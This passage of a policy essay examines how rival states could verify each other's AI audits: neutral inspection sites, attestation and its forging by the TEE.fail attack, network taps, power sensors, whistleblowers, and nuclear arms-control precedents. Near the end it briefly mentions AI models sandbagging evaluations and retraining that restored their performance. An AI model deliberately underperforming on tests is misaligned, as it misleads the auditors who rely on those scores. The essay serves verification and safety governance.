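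Agreement of this kind can persuade neutral readers more easily than it can persuade the two rivals. The editors who introduced the CNAS translation on Huxiu warned Chinese readers that it reflects an American way of thinking about China rather than objective facts.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian writes that many people in Washington fear that China has a secret advantage or that the tests miss something important, even though evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models behind. She considers this more a psychological problem than a question of capability, and argues that people seize on evidence that confirms their fear. The House Committee on Homeland Security likewise warns that Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Its report has a classified annex, so the public cannot judge all of its evidence.

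Qian is probably right that another verified benchmark score would do little to calm these fears. Worrying about unpublished models is still reasonable, because evaluations of published weights can't show whether such models exist. Evidence about whether a state has disclosed all its models, such as an inventory of its chips, would address this worry more directly than a more accurate score for a published model.

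### Signalling that AI development is benign

A capable model is not necessarily a threat, and State B may care more about what State A plans to do with its models than about their scores. Brundage therefore argues that states and companies urgently need credible ways to show that their AI poses no significant danger to third parties. He thinks that developers who cannot tell whether their competitors are being careful will tend to cut corners on safety for fear of being overtaken.

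Brundage's standard is demanding. Outsiders should be highly confident that:

- the developer won't cause a catastrophe by accident, help others cause one, or let them steal the technology for one
- its statements about evaluating and reducing risks are "complete and accurate"
- so are its statements about how people use the technology
- it has no current plan to harm others, and any change of plan would be visible early enough for others to respond.

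A verified audit can provide evidence for part of the second condition by showing that the reported test results are accurate. It cannot show that the results are complete, and it provides almost no evidence about plans.

Brundage proposes paying whistleblowers anywhere in the world who expose false claims. His examples include a secret data centre built with black-market chips and a laboratory that deceives auditors by choosing which model to show them. An engineer who knew about State A's 70% model could reveal its existence, which no proof of the 12% score would do. American regulators already pay rewards for reports of financial fraud. A scheme for AI would have to avoid rewarding people who invent accusations or leak trade secrets. Brundage also recognises that it could put whistleblowers in great danger, especially if they work on military AI.

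The main objection is that states often benefit from ambiguity and won't volunteer this kind of evidence. Brundage accepts that militaries might learn to prove that their AI is benign and then decide not to. They may want a system to look dangerous, or they may want to stay free to change their plans. State A would also take a risk by proving that its best model scores only 12%, because a rival might see this as weakness.

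If proofs became easy to produce, refusing to provide one might start to look suspicious, as it does when a seller won't let a buyer inspect a car. States face less of this pressure to disclose because their silence has more possible explanations. A state that publishes nothing may be hiding a powerful model, hiding the lack of one, or protecting unrelated details of its data centres.

The objection is strongest for secret military models. Companies that sell AI want customers to trust them, and some publish their weights for commercial reasons, which lets foreign governments test those models whether or not the companies' own government agrees. A state will probably want something in return for proof about its secret models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that countries may refuse to restrict their own companies unless they can see their rivals doing the same. A government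 that would never voluntarily publish proof about its best models might still provide it privately if that were the only way to get the same proof from a rival.

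## How rival states could check each other's audits

Suppose States A and B have agreed to give each other proof about their secret models, and State A goes first. It declares that Model A scores 12% on the chemistry test. State B wants to check this, but State A won't hand over the weights. State B doesn't want to reveal its test questions, because questions about chemical weapons show what whoever wrote them knows. State A also wants to hide weaknesses, such as ways to get past Model A's safeguards or break into State A's data centres. State A owns the building and machines where Model A runs.

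*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a "transparency-security tradeoff", in which evidence that satisfies a rival may make the state that provides it less secure. The report is about checking international agreements on AI in general, but the equipment it proposes could also be used to check an audit.

### Why State A's own machines are not enough

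State A could run the audit in a TEE and send State B an attestation of the code inside it. But State A has physical access to the machine, and the TEE.fail attack showed that this can be enough to forge an attestation. Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia did not intend the TEE features of its H100 generation to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Ansari found no method adequate against a highly capable state.

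State B can't simply inspect the chips. A leading AI chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to image them all without destroying the chip. There is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical. Suppose State B takes apart a random 20 of State A's 100 chips and can recognise any alteration. If State A has altered 20 of the 100, State B has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one of them. If State A has altered only one, the chance is 20%, and one altered chip may be enough to leak State B's questions.

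A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this problem, because it is equally convincing no matter who owns the machines. Harack and colleagues considered such proofs impractical at scale in 2025, though newer systems may have made them practical for short-answer tests. State A would need State B's questions to produce a proof. If State B is willing to hand them over, a proof may be the simplest choice. For secret questions, or long tasks with tools, the two states need machines that they both trust.

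### A site that both states control

Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre for verification. A third country or an international body would run it, and the two rival states would both inspect it, monitor it and control access. In normal operation, nothing would go in or out unless both states agreed.

The site's location matters because the host country could seize the site by force, whatever the agreement says. Harack and colleagues think a neutral country might be one of the best options. Sites in several countries would stop any one host from threatening closure to win concessions. Each side might also keep the right to wipe or destroy a site's memory devices if it feared an attack.

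Inspectors have well-tried methods for confirming what a building contains, many of them from nuclear arms control. They can compare the wiring with the plans, watch the doors and film the machines. They can also seal a case with glitter glue, photograph the random pattern of specks, and check on the next visit that it hasn't changed. Showing that something is absent, such as a hidden transmitter, is harder, and gets more difficult as electronics shrink. Harack and colleagues mention that even a small drone could carry a device into a data centre.

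The site could have no network connection, with couriers bringing the encrypted files and the keys separately. This would make theft harder, but it would also make the site harder to monitor, because camera footage couldn't leave the building either. Both states would need their own people there, or a narrow and closely controlled channel for the monitoring data.

Some checks may need human judgement. An assessor could examine agreed parts of the data inside the site and report only yes or no, perhaps by raising a flag that both sides can see from outside. An assessor's memory cannot be wiped like a computer's, so assessors might have to accept a ban on working for any government or leading AI company for some years. Harack and colleagues also consider making assessors live in isolation for years, but think this would be unworkable in most situations.

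### Linking the site to State A's data centre

A trusted site doesn't stop State A from taking a weak model there and using a stronger one at home. Harack and colleagues therefore want State A's own data centre to produce evidence of what its machines have done. Their ideal is "verifiable confidential computing", in which nobody else could see State A's computations, but State A could later prove exactly and completely what they were. No existing system achieves this, but they describe two approaches that might come close.

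In both approaches, equipment in State A's data centre makes commitments to the code, weights and data that State A uses, and sends only the commitments to State B. State A keeps the originals. Later it sends encrypted copies to the neutral site, where software checks that they match the commitments, runs State B's tests and reports the results.

One approach uses the TEEs in existing AI chips to make the commitments. States could introduce it fairly quickly, since some leading chips already have the necessary features. It depends on keys inside machines that State A owns, so Harack and colleagues assume that both states have inspected the hardware and monitor it continuously.

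The other approach puts recording devices on the network. They keep a full copy of the traffic for State A and send State B only the commitments. The AI chips can then be old, or ones State B doesn't trust. The recording devices have to be trustworthy, but they can be much simpler than an AI chip. The two states could manufacture them together, or use older types of circuit that inspectors can examine.

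Such simple devices may be too slow for the large volume of data that AI chips exchange when they work together. A more practical design would enclose a group of dozens to hundreds of chips and record only what enters and leaves the group. If neither state trusts the other's recorder, they could install one from each state and one from a third party, and an alarm that sounds if their commitments differ. State A could still try to smuggle data out, for example by hiding it in the last digits of timestamps, which look random.

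Power meters, microphones and vibration sensors could also help show whether somebody has tampered with the machines. These sensors have to be fairly crude, because power readings taken 1,000 times a second can reveal the data a chip is processing, even when the chip is in confidential mode. Harack and colleagues think that aggregated power readings avoid this danger. Chips could also answer a coded message from State B every few seconds, which would leave State A little time to alter the chips. But AI chips often break down, so a chip that stops answering is not good evidence of cheating.

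Armed forces have a special reason to refuse inspections, since they don't want a rival to know where their computers are. For them, Harack and colleagues suggest a data centre in a shipping container. Both states would inspect and seal it, and State A could then move it anywhere. The container would keep reporting through State A's network, which would hide its location. If it stopped reporting for longer than an agreed time, State A would have to bring it back for inspection.

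Harack and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme is not sufficient to verify computations that use outside tools such as the internet, because the model could send or receive data through them. A test in which Model A searches the web would need to use a fixed set of saved pages instead.

### Six layers of verification

State A could also have data centres that it hasn't declared. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the whole task into four parts. State B has to confirm that:

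- State A's declared models and their outputs came about as it claims
- the test results for those models are accurate
- State A has accounted for all the work done in its known data centres
- State A has no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

An audit of Model A covers only the test results. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each with methods for all four parts.

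| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log traces of their activity for confidential analysis | States may not trust the suppliers, and may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted record the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate how much computing took place, and trusted computers repeat samples of the declared work | Technical problems remain unsolved, and the method probably needs separate trusted computers |
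| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations and have a reason to do so | Success depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Accomplices may lie without being caught |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted signals | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

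The sensor layer resembles nuclear material accounting. If power readings suggest that State A's chips did 1,000 units of work, but its declared projects explain only 900, State A would have to account for the other 100. Trusted computers would also repeat samples of the declared work, because State A could otherwise invent a project to fill the gap.

Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat will break the rules wherever detection is least likely. If State B would discover a false test result 95% of the time but a hidden data centre only 30% of the time, State A would do better to build the data centre. Six layers of detection, each with an independent 30% chance of finding it, would together succeed about 88% of the time (1 − 0.7^6). In practice the layers would often fail together, because a small and loyal team at a remote site could escape whistleblowers, interviewers and spies.

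The layers are also less likely to reveal that State A is using an undeclared model than that it is training one. Baker and colleagues concentrate on activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months, such as training a leading model. The activity of a few chips running a finished model for a small group of weapons scientists could fall within the sensors' margin of error. Only the chip features and network taps might be precise enough to detect it, and only in machines that State B knows about.

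### Time, cost and readiness

Harack and colleagues estimate that states cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Their estimates for the separate parts vary:

- Devices outside the AI chips might take only several months of focused work to design, build and install.
- New features inside the chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI hardware.
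- Work on a neutral data centre could start immediately, but it would face security problems that have no publicly known robust solution.

They also note that nobody believes any civilian AI data centre could withstand a serious attack by a state with strong hacking abilities.

Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews the simplest to introduce, because they need little new technology. They expect that states could get around the chip-based and external devices until research advances substantially. They found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but many of these answers are still theoretical. They based their conclusions on published research and 18 interviews with experts, in a working paper that had not yet been formally peer reviewed. The two reports share an author, Miles Brundage, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement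 between unconnected teams would be.

Computing would probably be a small part of the cost of checking Model A. For a small model, even Schnabl and colleagues' slow prototype could process a test of this length for about $7. The building, the custom devices, the guards and the inspectors would cost far more. State A would also lose time, because an inspector might have to be present whenever its engineers replaced a chip.

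### One audit between State A and State B

Suppose the two states have built a neutral site without a network connection, and State A's data centre has been sending commitments to State B for a year.

The two states first publish the rules, which specify 500 short-answer questions on hazardous chemistry, a fixed harness and answer key, one run, and a single total score. State A publishes the hash of Model A's weights, and State B then publishes a commitment to its questions. State A might name a weak model, but its earlier commitments make this risky because software at the site can compare the declared weights with those that State A's machines actually ran.

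State B might use its questions to spy. If it asked about secret military projects it had already heard of, a high score would suggest that State A had trained the model on documents about them. To prevent this, chemists from a third country could read the questions inside the site and report only whether all 500 concern the agreed subject.

Next, the two states buy more servers than they need, and each state picks some at random to take apart. They install the rest together, seal the cases and turn on the cameras. Either side could have planted a transmitter or an altered chip. Inspecting the randomly chosen servers would probably expose widespread tampering, and shielded walls would block most signals, but a single altered chip might escape notice. Running the test on machines from two manufacturers would make the score harder to falsify.

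Couriers then bring the encrypted weights, questions and testing code. Both states have read the software that controls the run, and the machines' attestations confirm that this software is running. If State A sends different weights, their hash won't match and the run won't start. If State B's testing code contains a hidden instruction to copy the weights, the copy can't leave the machines, because the controlling software releases only the total.

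Even a total score reveals some information. A score from 0 to 500 can take 501 values, so it carries about nine bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). A model with 31 billion weights of 16 bits each contains about 500 billion bits, so State B could not steal the model this way. But nine bits could answer a few well-chosen questions about State A's secrets, which is another reason to have chemists review the test. If the states had agreed to release only whether Model A scored below 15%, the result would carry at most one bit.

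When the run ends, the machines send the signed result, 60 out of 500, to both states at the same moment, so if State B announces a different figure, State A can prove it wrong. State A might try to suppress an unwelcome score by cutting the power before the run ends, so the rules should require a repeat with the same weights, and State B should treat a refusal as a failed audit. Afterwards, staff from both states watch technicians destroy the memory devices.

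State B may still suspect sandbagging. It could ask the site to train a copy of Model A on a few worked examples and then repeat the run on that copy. This kind of training restored the sandbagging models' performance in the UK AI Security Institute's exercise. State A would risk fairly little by agreeing, because the retrained copy would never leave the site.

### Risks of developing the tools together

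Both states are more likely to trust equipment they helped design. Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of such cooperation: it could advance dangerous AI capabilities generally, help the rival catch up, expose other secrets, or give the rival an opportunity to do harm.

Bucknall and colleagues think the first two risks are small for much of the work on verification. For example, a better way to confirm how much computing power a training run used won't make anybody's model more capable. Methods that could reveal unknown properties of a model are riskier, so the partners could confirm only facts that both already know. The risk to other secrets is harder to avoid, because engineers may need to understand a rival's hardware to design a device for it. They suggest that devices that work with any AI chip could avoid some of this risk.

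The most serious danger to an audit is a hidden backdoor, and the main remedy is open development with rewards for finding flaws. Harack and colleagues add that paying only the first person to report each flaw would encourage people to report early. A government that found a flaw might prefer to keep it for its own use, whatever the reward. But someone else could always find and report the same flaw, which makes a backdoor in an open design less dependable. The two states could also install separately designed systems side by side, so that a backdoor in one would not be enough to defeat the audit.

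Bucknall and colleagues think rivals can more easily research verification together than test models together, partly because tests for weapons-related abilities involve sensitive knowledge. States A and B could therefore publish the design of the site and its devices while State B kept its chemistry questions secret.

### Precedents from arms control

Rival states have developed verification methods together before. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. This let them compare their methods on real explosions before their governments had to rely on those methods. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping progress on arms control agreements.

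The Open Skies Treaty shows how states can limit what an inspection reveals. Its members may fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. The observed country can inspect the aircraft before the flight or provide the aircraft itself. Releasing Model A's total without its answers similarly limits what an audit reveals. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021, even though its inspection method was workable.

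Equipment can also take years to prepare. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States had to check that missiles leaving a Soviet facility were not of a banned type, although some permitted missiles looked very similar. Harack and colleagues report that work on the technology for this check began years before the two countries signed.

The closest precedent for a secret-keeping audit is a method that Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed in 2014 for confirming that a nuclear warhead is genuine without revealing its design to the inspector. Neutrons pass through the warhead to an array of detectors. If the detectors started at zero, their readings would form a picture of the warhead's interior, so the owner secretly gives each one a starting count.

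Suppose a genuine warhead adds 300 to one detector and 450 to another. The owner starts them at 700 and 550, so both finish at 1,000. The inspector sees the same number on both detectors, apart from small random variation, and learns nothing about the design. A fake that adds 400 to the first detector would bring it to 1,100. The owner could cheat by choosing starting counts that bring the fake's totals to 1,000. To prevent this, the owner prepares several sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which to use on the warhead being checked and which to use on one already known to be genuine.

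The inspector therefore needs at least one genuine warhead for comparison, much as State B needs evidence that the weights at the site are the ones State A really uses. The warhead method can use simple detectors that have no electronics and are hard to tamper with unnoticed. An AI audit can't avoid the problem of trusting complicated chips, because nobody can measure a model's knowledge of chemistry without running it on a computer.

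### Where US–China diplomacy stands

The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI, which fall far short of inspecting each other's models. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue between their governments. At their next summit, in Washington in September, they agreed to create a channel for AI-related incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they also planned a November exchange in what the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said the dialogue is about the risks and benefits of AI.

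The plan most relevant to audits was for the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that before the November meeting US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent expected them to do so.

Exchanging testing practices is much easier than verifying each other's results. American officials might explain how they prompt a model to get the most out of it, and Chinese officials might explain how they choose chemistry questions. Both could improve their own tests without putting any model weights at risk. But neither side would learn how the other's models had scored, or whether the other used the methods it described.

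Such exchanges can still be worthwhile. According to Bucknall and colleagues, in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. The United States would benefit from safer Soviet weapons even if it couldn't inspect them. An exchange on AI testing could also help two states prepare for verification, because they need to agree on a test before they can check each other's results.

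Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The clearest result on AI concerned military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent's statement the next day that the leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes an account by the Chinese news agency Xinhua that Xi called for joint work to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

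It is unclear whether the planned exchange on testing took place. iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* reports that Trump said at least minimal safeguards would be positive, but when reporters asked what these would be, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions. The agreement on military decisions would also be very hard to check. Harack and colleagues rate the prospects for verifying detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons as very limited today, and still limited after five years of serious effort.

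Exchange and verification may not get far. Trump said in September that the United States was at least a year ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. CAISI and the other organisations that measured the gap have all reported a smaller lead. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) suggests that the two leaders remained far apart in November. Three days before they met, the United States had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

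The Straits Times quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, as saying an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chan also thought Trump was freer to approve discussions because he was confident in the American lead.

Chan is probably right about a treaty, but the two countries don't need one to test the equipment. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for independent teams to attack the proposed designs. American and Chinese engineers could start with a model whose weights are public, such as GLM-5.2, and questions that neither side needs to hide. They could then try to cheat each other at a jointly inspected site, and no secrets would leak if they succeeded.
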